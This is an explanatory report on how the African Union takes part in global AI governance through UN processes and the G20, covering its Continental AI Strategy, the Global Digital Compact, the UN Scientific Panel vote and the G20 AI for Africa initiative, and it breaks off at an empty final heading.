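# The African Union in global AI governance: the UN processes and the G20

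## Who speaks for Africa in international talks on AI, and what does the African Union ask for?

The African Union (AU) is an organisation of 55 African states with its headquarters in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. It replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002 and works on peace and security, trade, health, infrastructure and, for the past decade or so, artificial intelligence (AI). The AU urges its members to write national AI strategies and laws. It also takes part in global AI governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions through which governments try to steer how companies and states build and use AI. It does this mainly in the United Nations (UN) and in the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the AU itself. Success in either forum can mean getting AU wording into the agreed text, changing what others do, or just attending, which is much the easiest of the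 three.

### Who can commit whom

Under the African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council*, the Assembly of heads of state and government is the supreme organ. It decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. Member states must follow its regulations and directives or face sanctions, but its declarations, resolutions and recommendations are not binding. An Executive Council of ministers ranks below the Assembly, and ambassadors usually prepare what the two bodies adopt. Polity's *African Union* (2026) reports more than 2,000 decisions since 2002.

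The AU Commission is the African Union's secretariat. Its tasks, according to the AU, include representing the union within the mandate that the Assembly and the Council give it, drafting common positions and coordinating member states in international negotiations. A common position is a stance that African states agree on before negotiations. The Commission can draft one, but the states have to adopt it and then keep to it. Amani Africa's *Mapping the Roles of the African Union Commission* (2023) likewise describes the Commission as implementing decisions, while the member states take the substantive ones. A contributor to Afronomicslaw, a blog on international economic law, sees a weakness in this arrangement, because the secretariat responsible for coordinating everyone has no supranational mandate and so cannot overrule a government.

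*Common African positions on global issues* (Adeoye, 2020) called the negotiation of such positions convoluted and "politically stressful". Many states struggle with the work before and after adoption, and the AU depends too much on outside partners to pay for the process. Bankole Adeoye has since become the AU's commissioner for political affairs, peace and security.

Only states can vote at the UN. The United Nations lists the AU as an observer, a status the General Assembly transferred to it from the Organisation of African Unity on 15 August 2002. The African Group represents the African side when governments negotiate a UN text. It consists of the 54 AU members that are also UN members, which excludes only the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic. According to the African Union's *The African Group*, the chair rotates monthly among the ambassadors, and the AU's observer mission serves as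 secretariat, arranging meetings and handling logistics. The African Group often aligns itself with the G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. In a statement the African Union (2025) published in October 2025, the African Group's speaker began by endorsing Iraq's statement on behalf of the G77 and China. An AU demand may therefore go through two rounds of compromise before it reaches a UN text.

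The AU has been a full member of the G20 since September 2023. It speaks there under its own name, alongside South Africa, the only African country with its own seat. This gives the AU a stronger standing than it has at the UN, but G20 declarations are not legally binding, and the AU's agreement to one does not oblige any of its 55 member governments to act.

Smart Africa is a separate alliance of African governments, with corporate members, that promotes digital policy from Kigali, Rwanda. It has no mandate to speak for the AU. Any African government can also sign a declaration or host a summit without asking the AU.

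### How the Continental AI Strategy came about

The fullest account of what the African Union (AU) wants is its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which took five years to produce. In 2019, the AU's ministers for communication and information technology met in Sharm El Sheikh and asked for a working group on AI that would study, among other things, a common African stance. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) traces what happened next. Egypt chaired the group, which first met in February 2021 and set out to write a single African strategy. Little was heard of it after that. In May 2022, it emerged that a panel of experts on emerging technologies and the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, were drafting a strategy, but it was unclear whether this was the ministers' project or a separate one.

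In the end, the Commission's infrastructure and energy department led the work on the Strategy that the AU adopted, with technical support from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Staff of AUDA-NEPAD and Smart Africa appear among the contributors, but the two tracks did not merge. In February 2025, seven months after the adoption, AUDA-NEPAD published a second continental document, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa* (2025), and presented it as a complement. Yilma and Wodajo treat the Strategy as the principal instrument of the two.

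African ministers endorsed the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy at a virtual meeting from 11 to 13 June 2024, together with the African Digital Compact, a broader policy document. According to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), both were to be Africa's contribution to the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members were then negotiating. The Executive Council followed in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July 2024. In its decision (African Union, 2024), the Council asked member states to have their UN missions argue for the African Digital Compact, and to take an active part in global talks on AI and promote the Strategy there. It also asked the Commission to send both documents to the UN Secretary-General, and called on lenders such as the World Bank and the African Development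 Bank to find money for them. But the decision was to have no "financial, legal and structural implications" for the Union, so the Council endorsed a long programme of work without attaching a budget or posts to it.

Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the Commission, told the Council that the two texts would serve as "advocacy instruments" in the UN negotiations. Yilma and Wodajo infer that the Strategy's main aim was to put an African view into a global text, not to govern AI in Africa. The timing supports this inference, but the contents support it less, since thirteen of the Strategy's fifteen action areas concern matters inside Africa, such as schools, start-ups and datasets. Only the last two concern relations with the rest of the world.

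### Section 2.4.6.3: getting into the room

The AU's case on global AI governance takes up about a page and a half of the Strategy. It begins with a list of a dozen forums that discuss AI, including the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD and the World Bank. The AU argues that developed countries host most of these discussions and that Africa has little presence in them.

The AU gives several reasons for Africa's limited participation in these talks. Most meetings take place in cities in developed countries, and travel to them is expensive. Africans often lack information about events that affect them. Experts in Africa cannot follow some of the technical sessions because they lack training in the technology and the policy. The AU also cites brain drain, though its wording is odd, since it says that experts from Africa are "at the center of discussions" in these forums. Presumably they attend for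 employers elsewhere, so African governments benefit little from their expertise. The AU offers no figures for any of these reasons.

As a first remedy, the Commission is to coordinate and lead Africa's participation through a high-level mechanism that brings together member states, the regional economic communities (blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa) and the AU's own organs. Workshops before each major event are to produce common positions. Diplomats, technology ministry officials and the political leaders of AU organs are to receive training. A web portal would announce relevant events, and member states would bid to host some of them, which would address the complaint about location.

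The AU also proposes no fund for travel, and this section doesn't cover brain drain, though elsewhere the AU asks governments for policies that keep AI talent at home. None of the actions has a date or a cost, and almost all of them concern who attends the talks and how well prepared they are. The AU wants governance that is "inclusive, balanced, equitable and accessible", but the section contains no specific rules for a global agreement, which were left to the common positions. The section mentions G20 membership only as a way to form partnerships and narrow the technological gap.

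### A say in the rules and access to the means

The AU wants a say in the rules for AI and access to the means of building it: computing power, data, skills and finance.

The argument for giving African governments a say in international decisions on AI is that these decisions may affect millions of their people. Africa has over 1.46 billion people by the AU's count, or 18% of the world's population. Half of them are online and already live with AI systems that others make. The AU's mission to the UN made the same argument for developing countries in general at a 2024 meeting of the UN's Economic and Social Council, according to Nairametrics, a Nigerian business news site.

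A second argument is that AI systems can carry biases their developers do not notice, because developers usually take their data from rich countries and work in teams that are not diverse. Nthati Moorosi, the Lesotho minister who chaired the June 2024 meeting, extended this argument to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Moorosi said that Africa's "unique needs and contexts" must count when the world works on it. Outsiders can meet this argument more easily than the argument from exposure, because a company can buy better data without any African state getting a vote, while the argument from exposure cannot be met that way.

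The AU supports its requests for AI resources by pointing to how few Africa has. At a conference in Addis Ababa in May 2025, Selma Malika Haddadi, deputy chairperson of the Commission, put Africa's share of the world's AI compute at 1%, and Lerato Mataboge, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, put its share of AI talent at 3%. Mataboge added that over 83% of AI start-up funding in the first quarter of 2025 had gone to Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt, as the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025) reports. Researchers in most African countries cannot get the computing platforms, storage and large datasets they need. The AU proposes sharing these across borders because few states could afford them alone.

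The AU's position on who should pay is less settled. In the Strategy, it wants African AI to rely primarily on African governments and companies, for the sake of "sovereign AI capabilities". But it also calls funding from Africa's private sector insignificant and plans to raise money abroad. It asks foreign companies to contribute partly because they often profit from data that African users generate, so the request is closer to asking for a return on that data than asking for aid.

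In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) analysed 99 AU documents and statements from 2017 to 2024. Throughout them, the AU openly reports shortages, such as the lack of electricity for some 590 million people, and treats them as the reason to act now. It expects its policies to attract the resources they depend on. Turobov admires the ambition but warns that most of the documents are non-binding and that the vision may increasingly exceed what institutions can deliver.

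The two demands are connected, since a delegate who cannot follow a technical session gains little from a seat. Governments can give African states a say by changing a committee's membership, but someone has to pay for compute, and much of it belongs to companies, which are not members of the UN or the G20.

### Kigali and Addis Ababa

Two texts from spring 2025 show how far these demands held. The first, the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence of 4 April 2025, came from a summit in Kigali, not from the AU. Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and its technology ministry hosted the summit with the World Economic Forum, according to C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025). The Kenyan company Qhala, Smart Africa and the Rwandan centre steered the drafting, with support from the Gates Foundation, according to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa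 AI Declaration at global summit* (2025). The Star counts 54 signatories. The list in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that these are 52 states, the AU and Smart Africa. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania are not on the list.

The Kigali signatories promised training, open datasets, shared computing centres and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. They also announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund from public, private and philanthropic sources, but did not name a contributor. They did not ask for seats in global bodies. For coordination, they endorsed an Africa AI Council under Smart Africa's steering committee, which the AU Commission co-chairs with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The Strategy had given the coordinating role to the Commission alone.

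The second text is the communiqué of 17 May 2025 from the Addis Ababa conference, which the Commission convened with the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation. The African Union issued it in the name of the Commission and the participants, who came from more than 40 African countries. As a statement by a meeting, it has less standing than a decision of the Assembly or the Executive Council. It contains both demands. The participants called for a "more balanced, cohesive, accessible and representative" governance of AI worldwide and committed to developing compute, data and skills. Six weeks after Kigali, they also recognised the Commission's role in leading Africa's participation. The request for an "AI Africa Policy" and the call for a continental governance mechanism were new.

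In April 2026, ministers on the African Union Peace and Security Council, the AU's standing body for conflict matters, took a harder tone. Their *Communiqué* (2026) repeated both demands but used the term "AI sovereignty". The ministers favoured industrial policies that support data localisation (keeping data on servers inside the country), technology transfer and the disclosure of source code. The Kigali and Addis Ababa texts made no such concrete demands on foreign companies. A Common African Position on AI was still unfinished seven years after Sharm El Sheikh, and the ministers told the Commission to speed up work on it, covering AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development.

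### Existential risk

Section 2.4.6.3 of the Strategy recommends that the Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and on "future planetary and existential risks of AI", that is, dangers to humanity's survival or long-term future. The Strategy contains no plan for this. Its chapter on safety covers cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation, images of child abuse and autonomous weapons. Its closest reference to existential risk is a warning that military AI could wrongly predict a conflict and set off escalating threats. Turobov quotes an AU document from the start of the period that calls AI "the last invention of humanity", but by 2024 the AU had mostly turned to education, agriculture and health.

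The phrase about existential risks does not appear in the texts that followed the Strategy's adoption. The Addis Ababa participants confirmed the Commission's leading role in nearly the same words but left these risks out. The Kigali signatories took note of the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, the first of which was about the dangers of the most advanced systems. They also endorsed an African scientific panel, but its subjects are risks, opportunities and social and economic effects in Africa. The communiqué of April 2026 does not mention existential risks either. The Strategy also proposed an expert group on peace and security, and the AU now has an advisory group on AI, governance, peace and security, under Samson Itodo. The Peace and Security Council asked the Commission and this group for periodic reports on developments in AI, "including emerging risks", and endorsed "meaningful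 human control".

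## What part has the African Union played in the UN's work on AI?

The UN's present work on AI governance started with the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres announced on 26 October 2023. It had twelve months to recommend how the world should govern AI. Its 39 members served in a personal capacity, so neither the AU nor any other organisation or government had a seat. The UN picked the members from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

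### Six Africans in a personal capacity

The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists six members under African countries: Abeba Birhane (Ethiopia), Mohamed Farahat (Egypt), James Manyika (Zimbabwe), Seydina Moussa Ndiaye (Senegal), Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem (South Africa) and Philip Thigo (Kenya). They made up 15% of the Body, a little below Africa's 18% share of the world's population and far below its 28% share of UN member states.

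Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, was one of the two co-chairs, and Birhane worked for the Mozilla Foundation. Both are examples of what the AU complains about, African experts who join these discussions on behalf of employers outside Africa. Ndiaye and Ruttkamp-Bloem taught at African universities, Farahat was a legal consultant and Thigo advised the Kenyan government. None of the six was listed with an AU post, and because members serve in a personal capacity, they take no instructions from the AU.

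The UN AI Advisory Body took up the AU's two demands early, seven months before the AU adopted its Continental AI Strategy. The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), published that December, said that many communities, particularly in the Global South, had been "largely missing" from talks on AI. It called for all member states to take part equally in global governance, and for wider access to data, compute and talent.

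### Whom the Advisory Body heard

The UN AI Advisory Body gathered reactions to its interim report at a series of events between January and May 2024. An annex to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, lists fifteen of these events under Europe and two under Africa. The only entry that names the AU is listed under Europe, a dialogue with the OECD in March 2024. According to the Council of Europe (2024), the British government sponsored the dialogue, which took place at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, and people from the AU Commission and the AU's working group on AI attended. So the AU had a channel to the Body, but the annex gives only the name, date and region of each event. It does not show what the AU's delegates asked for or whether anyone acted on it.

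The annex also lists a session with the UN's Latin American and Caribbean group and a meeting of digital officials from ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc. It lists no meeting with the African Group, although African ambassadors could attend the briefings for all member states.

The Body also received more than 250 written submissions from 43 countries, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. No submission from the AU itself has been found, but African research institutes did send their views. The think tank Research ICT Africa, in *RIA provides feedback on the UN's interim report on AI governance* (2024), backed the Body's concern about concentrated power and asked for more attention to redress and redistribution. A second submission came from the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which held an expert meeting on the interim report. Stone, Adeleke and Adams (2023),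 in *Submission to the UN on the UN Interim Report*, list the institutions involved, which include the African Development Bank, South Africa's Human Rights Commission, Google and Mozilla, but not the AU. Both submissions are the institutes' own and are not evidence of an AU position.

### The 118 states outside

In its final report, published on 19 September 2024, the Advisory Body counted the states that are party to seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven states are party to all seven, while 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, are party to none. UNCTAD's breakdown of the same count shows another 21 states in just one initiative.

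The figure of 118 supports the AU's complaint that Africa has little presence in these forums, and it comes from a source with no African mandate. However, the Body did not count a country as involved solely because it belongs to the AU or the European Union, so the AU's seat in the G20, one of the forums compared, moved no African state out of the 118. This rule is reasonable if the aim is to count governments that have endorsed a text, but it means the figure would stay the same however active the AU became in the G20.

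The Body was sympathetic but cautious about widening access to the means of building AI. It reported that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models. It proposed a network of training centres and a global fund, and put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. By comparison, the digital stream of an existing UN development fund had paid for one project, worth $250,000. Yet the Body thought it "unrealistic" to promise compute that even the richest countries struggle to get. It wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide", a much more modest goal than the sovereign AI capabilities the AU seeks.

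### The African Digital Compact and the global one

While the experts worked, governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact. African preparation began in good time, but the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) organised it. UNECA held a review meeting in Cape Town on 4 and 5 July 2023 with officials, companies, academics and civil society groups from 32 of its member states. The resulting *Draft policy declaration on the African contribution to the global digital compact* (2023) asks for a global fund for infrastructure innovation and for technology transfer. It suggests a worldwide target under which a gigabyte of mobile data would cost at most 2% of an average monthly income. It also recommends that African countries pool their infrastructure purchases and bargain as one bloc to bring prices down. The declaration was the advice of a mixed group of stakeholders, and no AU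 organ backed it.

The AU's own contribution, the *African Digital Compact* (2024), followed a year later. A team in the Commission's infrastructure and energy department wrote it with technical support from GIZ, the German development agency. The eighth of its ten pillars covers AI, and the tenth covers global digital cooperation and governance. Appendix I offers guidance to African countries "in Anticipation of the Forthcoming UN Global Digital Compact Negotiations". In the preface, Moussa Faki Mahamat told African countries to coordinate common positions on AI governance and speak with a unified voice.

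Negotiations on the Global Digital Compact were already under way when the AU's Executive Council endorsed the document in the summer of 2024. World leaders adopted the compact by consensus on 22 September, about nine weeks later. African diplomats may well have used earlier drafts of the AU text, but the AU adopted it as a common position too late to shape the first versions of the compact.

There is also some doubt about how widely the AU consulted. The Commission described extensive consultations with companies, academics and civil society. Shilongo, writing for the Mozilla Foundation with the civil society groups Pollicy and the Media Institute of Southern Africa, described a letter to the AU's infrastructure commissioner, signed by about 45 organisations and individuals, that asked for full participation in the July meeting. The signatories had received no reply when Shilongo wrote.

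The Global Digital Compact contains two concrete commitments on AI, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on governance, both within the UN. In the summary of the African Digital Compact, the AU sets out nine "strategic imperatives". The eighth is to encourage "the ethical regulation of artificial intelligence" and support innovation, and the ninth is to close the digital governance gap for African countries. These match the global text in general purpose, but neither the panel nor the dialogue is among the nine imperatives. The AU instead uses the summary to propose an African Digital Cooperation Forum, which would share knowledge and attract investment for projects on the continent. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of a recommendation by the Advisory Body.

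Even a much closer match would not prove that the AU influenced the UN, because the AU may have borrowed from the UN instead. The AU's drafters had a UN draft when they wrote the African Digital Compact. One chapter concerns the compact's "synergy" with that draft, and an appendix maps one text onto the other. Some of the shared themes are older than the UN draft. Internet fragmentation, human rights online and the regulation of AI are among the AU's imperatives, but the UN's own commission had already used them as headings in Cape Town.

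Other negotiators wanted much of what the AU wanted. The G77 and China, for instance, have consistently called for developing countries to be fairly included in AI governance. Good evidence of AU influence would be a phrase that African negotiators proposed, that no larger bloc was already asking for, and that then entered a later draft.

### Resolution 79/325 and the vote on the Scientific Panel

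Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set out how the panel and the dialogue would work. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was to have 40 experts who would assess the technology's risks, opportunities and impact. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance was to bring governments together to discuss policy and build consensus.

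Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, but that nobody should mistake this for giving up its priorities, above all capacity-building and meaningful participation in AI processes. The group seems to have settled for less than it wanted. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* covers the debate but quotes no African delegate on AI, and the G77's statement does not single out any African demand.

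The United States let the AI resolution through that day, although at the same meeting it asked for a vote on another text and was alone in voting against that one. The US position had hardened by February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the Panel's members. The US delegate requested a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that a vote had been called. The Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

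No African state voted against the Panel; only the United States and Paraguay did. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian expert, but the UN's summary contains no explanation from Tunisia. The summary also doesn't name the states in favour, so it doesn't show how many African governments were among the 117 that voted yes or the 72 members that cast no vote. A missing vote need not be a political signal, because states that fall two years behind on their UN contributions can lose their vote. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana and Togo had just paid enough to get below that threshold. The summary's account of the debate on the Panel includes ten delegates, none from an African country.

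At least three of the Panel's members come from Africa: Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, Joyce Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda and Vukosi Marivate of South Africa (AI4D, 2026). The full number may be higher, because AI4D, a network of African AI laboratories, was announcing only its own people. Bissyandé, who is also a professor at the University of Luxembourg, said he would push for assessments that centre on "the lived realities of developing countries", including AI safety and security and the inclusion of more languages.

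That is close to what the AU would want from the Panel, but the AU cannot instruct any of the three. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) reports that the UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates and that they serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. African governments have a say in what the Panel's annual reports lead to, because they are meant to inform the talks between governments.

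### From Addis Ababa to Geneva

The first round of those talks, the Global Dialogue, was set for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. To prepare for it, the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) and its sister commission for Western Asia held a regional consultation during UNECA's annual science and technology forum. According to the programme in UNECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* (2026), the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who co-chaired the Global Dialogue, spoke online at the opening. The panel included an Egyptian official, several company founders, academics and an adviser from GIZ. Saidou Madougou, the AU Commission's director for education, science, technology and innovation, spoke at the close. A different department led the work on the Continental AI Strategy.

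The consultation produced the Addis Ababa Declaration, which is separate from the communiqué that the AU Commission had issued in the same city a year before. The declaration was meant to give the Geneva meeting "concrete policy messages" from the region. As in Cape Town three years earlier, the UN convened the consultation and the AU took part, so the declaration does not have the standing of an AU common position, even if African delegates found it useful.

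Meanwhile, AU bodies were calling for better coordination. In February 2026, the Assembly named Abiy Ahmed, the prime minister of Ethiopia, as the AU's champion for AI and digital health. In April, ministers on the African Union Peace and Security Council called for "coordinated positions" in global talks on AI rules. They also encouraged a network of national AI centres to help Africa present a common position. These were still plans less than three months before the Geneva meeting.

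On 1 and 2 July, the UN commission hosted another consultation in Addis Ababa, this time on carrying out the Global Digital Compact and the outcomes of an older UN process on the information society. According to UNECA's *Operationalizing Africa's WSIS+20 Agenda* (2026), member states, regional blocs and UN agencies discussed a digital roadmap for Africa up to 2035.

Researchers outside the AU saw the risk in going to Geneva without an agreed position. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), published four days before the meeting, warns that African states will keep negotiating one by one with the dominant regulatory blocs unless a binding common framework treats the AU's Strategy as the baseline. The think tank also feared that outside powers would offer selective incentives and split the continent's position.

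It did see an opening in the Dialogue's mandate to promote interoperability, which means making different countries' AI rules work together. African delegations could insist that the AU's framework be one of the reference points, provided they arrived with a coordinated position. This is a more practical aim than a general call for inclusion, because other governments would have to take the AU's framework into account when aligning their own rules. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input*, prepared for the Dialogue, drew on consultations with experts and institutions across the continent. As in 2024, the institute made the submission on its own behalf.

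### Military AI

The AU seems to play little part in the UN's work on military AI and has been more active through its own Peace and Security Council. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the Council's work, which included a request for options on governing AI, including its military uses, across the continent. In March 2025, the Council called for a Common African Position and an African Charter on AI. A year later, it backed rules in line with international humanitarian law and voiced concern about the weaponisation of AI. In April 2026, the Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* still listed AU participation in UN talks on lethal weapons among its three recommendations. African states can take part in those talks themselves, but they have no agreed AU position to defend because the common position is unfinished.

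## What did G20 membership bring the African Union on AI up to the end of 2025?

The AU has its own seat in G20 negotiations, which it lacks at the UN. The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors and later became a summit of leaders. It has no permanent secretariat. According to the African Union's *G20 Leadership Summit 2025* (2025), a different country holds the presidency each year and coordinates the agenda with help from the previous and next holders.

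The G20 works on two tracks. Finance ministers and central bankers run the Finance Track, and the leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas, run the other, which covers everything from agriculture to the digital economy. Officials prepare texts in working groups, and the sherpas negotiate the leaders' year-end declaration. Members decide by consensus, and because their declarations are not binding, a new presidency can continue its predecessor's projects or let them lapse. The presidency rotates among countries, and the AU has to work through whichever country holds it.

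### From guest to member

G20 leaders admitted the AU as a member at their New Delhi summit on 9 September 2023. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that the AU had previously attended as an "invited international organization". As a member, it takes part in each year's negotiations by right and no longer needs a new invitation from each host.

The AU first had to settle who would speak for it. At summits, the head of state who chairs the Union leads the delegation, assisted by the chairperson of the AU Commission. The Assembly agreed on this compromise in February 2024 after a dispute, and the Wilson Center doubted that it would work in the long term. At lower levels, ministers from member states lead, with a commissioner assisting. Angola's foreign minister, Téte António, headed the delegation at the first foreign ministers' meeting of 2025. The sherpa was Albert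 Muchanga, then the AU's commissioner for economic development and trade, and the deputy sherpa came from Angola's foreign service, according to the African Union (2025). Because the AU's chair changes every year, the Commission must provide most of the continuity.

The Assembly also chose six priorities for the AU's first three years in the G20. They cover the AU's long-term development plan (Agenda 2063), reform of the international financial institutions, farming, energy, trade, and a combined item on credit ratings and investment in medicines. AI is not among them, possibly because the Assembly set the list five months before the Executive Council adopted the Continental AI Strategy. As a result, AI would get attention in the G20 only if a presidency wanted it to.

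Brazil held the G20 presidency in 2024, the AU's first year as a full member. The G20 had adopted AI principles in 2019 and had discussed AI mainly in its Digital Economy Working Group. Under Brazil, the digital ministers attached to their declaration a text on the resources countries need to develop and use AI, according to South Africa's plans, reprinted in Timcke (2024), *G20 Task Force 3*. UNESCO helped to write the text and also supported a toolkit for governments to assess their readiness for AI. This work was close to the AU's concern with access to the means of building AI, but there is no sign that the AU proposed the text or the toolkit. The AU did launch an open science initiative with Brazil, South Africa and China, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO named key partner for G20 in 2025*.

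### South Africa's task force

On 1 December 2024, South Africa became the first African country to hold the G20 presidency. In its concept note, the G20 South Africa Presidency (2025) proposed three temporary task forces, the third on AI, data governance and innovation. This task force was to work across both G20 tracks and produce an "AI for Africa" initiative, a Technology Policy Assistance Facility, two workshops and a high-level statement.

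Mondli Gungubele, South Africa's deputy minister of communications, called the task force a "nerve centre" that would follow AI through all the G20's working groups, including those on tourism, health and education. In *3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*, he also said that the presidency's priorities had to draw on the AU's strategies. The AU had backed the plan from the start. In February 2025, António welcomed the facility and linked the initiative to the Continental AI Strategy.

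The AU's most tangible written contribution was a paper on data governance for AI, produced with the UN's office for digital technologies and Research ICT Africa. The paper accompanied a workshop where participants encouraged technology companies to contribute to national AI development, "including where they extract data value". The AU asks for something similar from foreign companies in its Strategy. The quoted passage is in an annex to the task force's final text, but the leaders did not take it up in their paragraphs on AI.

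UNESCO set up the Technology Policy Assistance Facility to help governments write AI strategies, policies and laws by drawing on research and other countries' experience. The facility offers advice and does not finance computing centres or datasets. It resembles work UNESCO was already doing. Capital Ethiopia's *AI in Africa* (2025) reports that by October 2025 UNESCO had worked with 77 countries, 29 of them African, to turn its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI into national policy. A ministry with few lawyers who know AI could still find the help valuable.

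### Cape Town, 30 September 2025

The task force issued its final text in Cape Town on 30 September. The AI for Africa Conference, hosted by South Africa with UNESCO's support, opened in the city the same day. Selma Malika Haddadi, deputy chairperson of the AU Commission, gave the keynote. In *Keynote Statement*, she said that the AU's place at the G20 table "is not courtesy" and that a full member is responsible for "co-authoring outcomes". She wanted Africa to invest in computing power, treat its data as a strategic asset and enter partnerships "from a position of strength". The speech ended with an appeal for support for the initiative, but it contained no figures and no request to any particular government.

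Some offers did follow. UNESCO said it would train 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 people who work in the courts. The British government presented two projects as its response to the initiative in *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. It put £1 million into a £2.75 million programme that tests which AI tools are useful in Africa and Asia. It also announced an AI safety hub at the University of Cape Town to study AI-related harms and bring African researchers into global rule-making. The hub is the twelfth laboratory in an existing British and Canadian network and the first to focus on policy and governance, according to IDRC, the Canadian agency that co-funds it. Britain might well have funded the hub without a G20 initiative.

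Germany was more reserved. In *AI for Africa Conference 2025* (2025), the German development ministry (BMZ) expressed "strong interest" in the commitments of G20 members but announced no money of its own. The South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries, mentioned that an "AI for Africa Fund" was under discussion. Neither the task force's text nor the leaders' declaration refers to such a fund.

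### Johannesburg without the United States

G20 leaders met in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025 for the first G20 summit in Africa. The United States boycotted the summit after President Donald Trump accused South Africa's government of persecuting white Afrikaners, which the government denied. The other members adopted a declaration on the first day despite Argentina's opposition, according to allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025).

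For the AU, the summit was a symbolic high point, and the leaders wrote that Africa's voice "should continue to be amplified". But the US boycott weakened what they agreed on AI. The initiative depends on voluntary contributions, above all of computing power, and the United States, which has the largest AI companies, had not joined in asking for them. It was also about to take over the G20 presidency. The leaders reaffirmed that the G20 works by consensus and that all members take part in its summits on an equal footing, although the United States was absent and another member rejected the text.

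### The AI for Africa Initiative, draft by draft

South Africa's concept note of December 2024 already contains the initiative, and no earlier AU proposal for it has come to light. Its stated purpose was to speed up the implementation of the AU's Continental AI Strategy, so the AU supplied the policy and South Africa the opening. The two then worked out the details together. In April 2025, Opp and Massally (2025), in *South Africa sets its ambitious G20 agenda for digital public infrastructure*, wrote that South Africa and the AU still aimed to build "the necessary coalitions and plans". (The AU's conference in Addis Ababa that May also used the label "AI for Africa" but was a separate event.)

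The task force set out the result in the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025). Gungubele had spoken of a ministerial declaration, which members would have had to adopt jointly. A chair's statement is weaker, because the chair can issue it without everyone's agreement. Eight weeks later, the G20 leaders reused much of its text in their declaration (G20, 2025) and changed some of the verbs.

| | Concept note, December 2024 | Chair's Statement, 30 September 2025 | Leaders' declaration, 22 November 2025 |
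|---|---|---|---|
| The initiative | a planned "launch" | "acknowledged" | "welcome the launch" |
| Who developed it | no one named | the AU, with South Africa | no one named |
| The AU's AI Strategy | the initiative should speed it up | absent | absent from the AI paragraphs |
| Computing power | a gap to close | "We will promote access" | "encourage the promotion of access" |
| Resources | "voluntary and in-kind commitments" from members and companies | "voluntary contributions" | "voluntary contributions" |
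| UNESCO's facility | a planned deliverable | "welcomed" | "note" |

The initiative won stronger support from the leaders than from the task force. The leaders "welcome" it, which is warmer in diplomatic language than the task force's "acknowledge", and their text carries more authority. But their wording on compute, the AU's most expensive demand, was weaker. Only the task force promised, though imprecisely, that "we will promote access". The leaders "encourage the promotion of access", which leaves the action to others.

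The AU also lost its credit as the initiative's developer. The leaders described the initiative only as a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the AU. They did not name the Strategy it was meant to carry out, although elsewhere in the declaration they supported the implementation of the AU's agriculture programme by name.

The AU did better on wording. Both the task force and the leaders encouraged "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities", which echoes the AU's Strategy. They also listed the same needs for Africa as the AU does: compute, talent, data and infrastructure. South Africa chaired the talks and shared these aims, so it is hard to tell whether South Africa or the AU got this wording included.

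The leaders attached no sum, deadline or contributor to any of this. They named nobody to run the platform and asked nobody to report on it. They were more exact on other subjects, so the declaration's non-binding form does not explain these omissions. They committed to implementing their task force's approaches to food security and to reviewing progress. They set a 2030 target on young people who are out of work and education, and asked two international organisations to help monitor it. The Compact with Africa, a G20 programme to attract private investment, had a new World Bank fund with several donors and a second phase that runs until 2033.

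### What has arrived since

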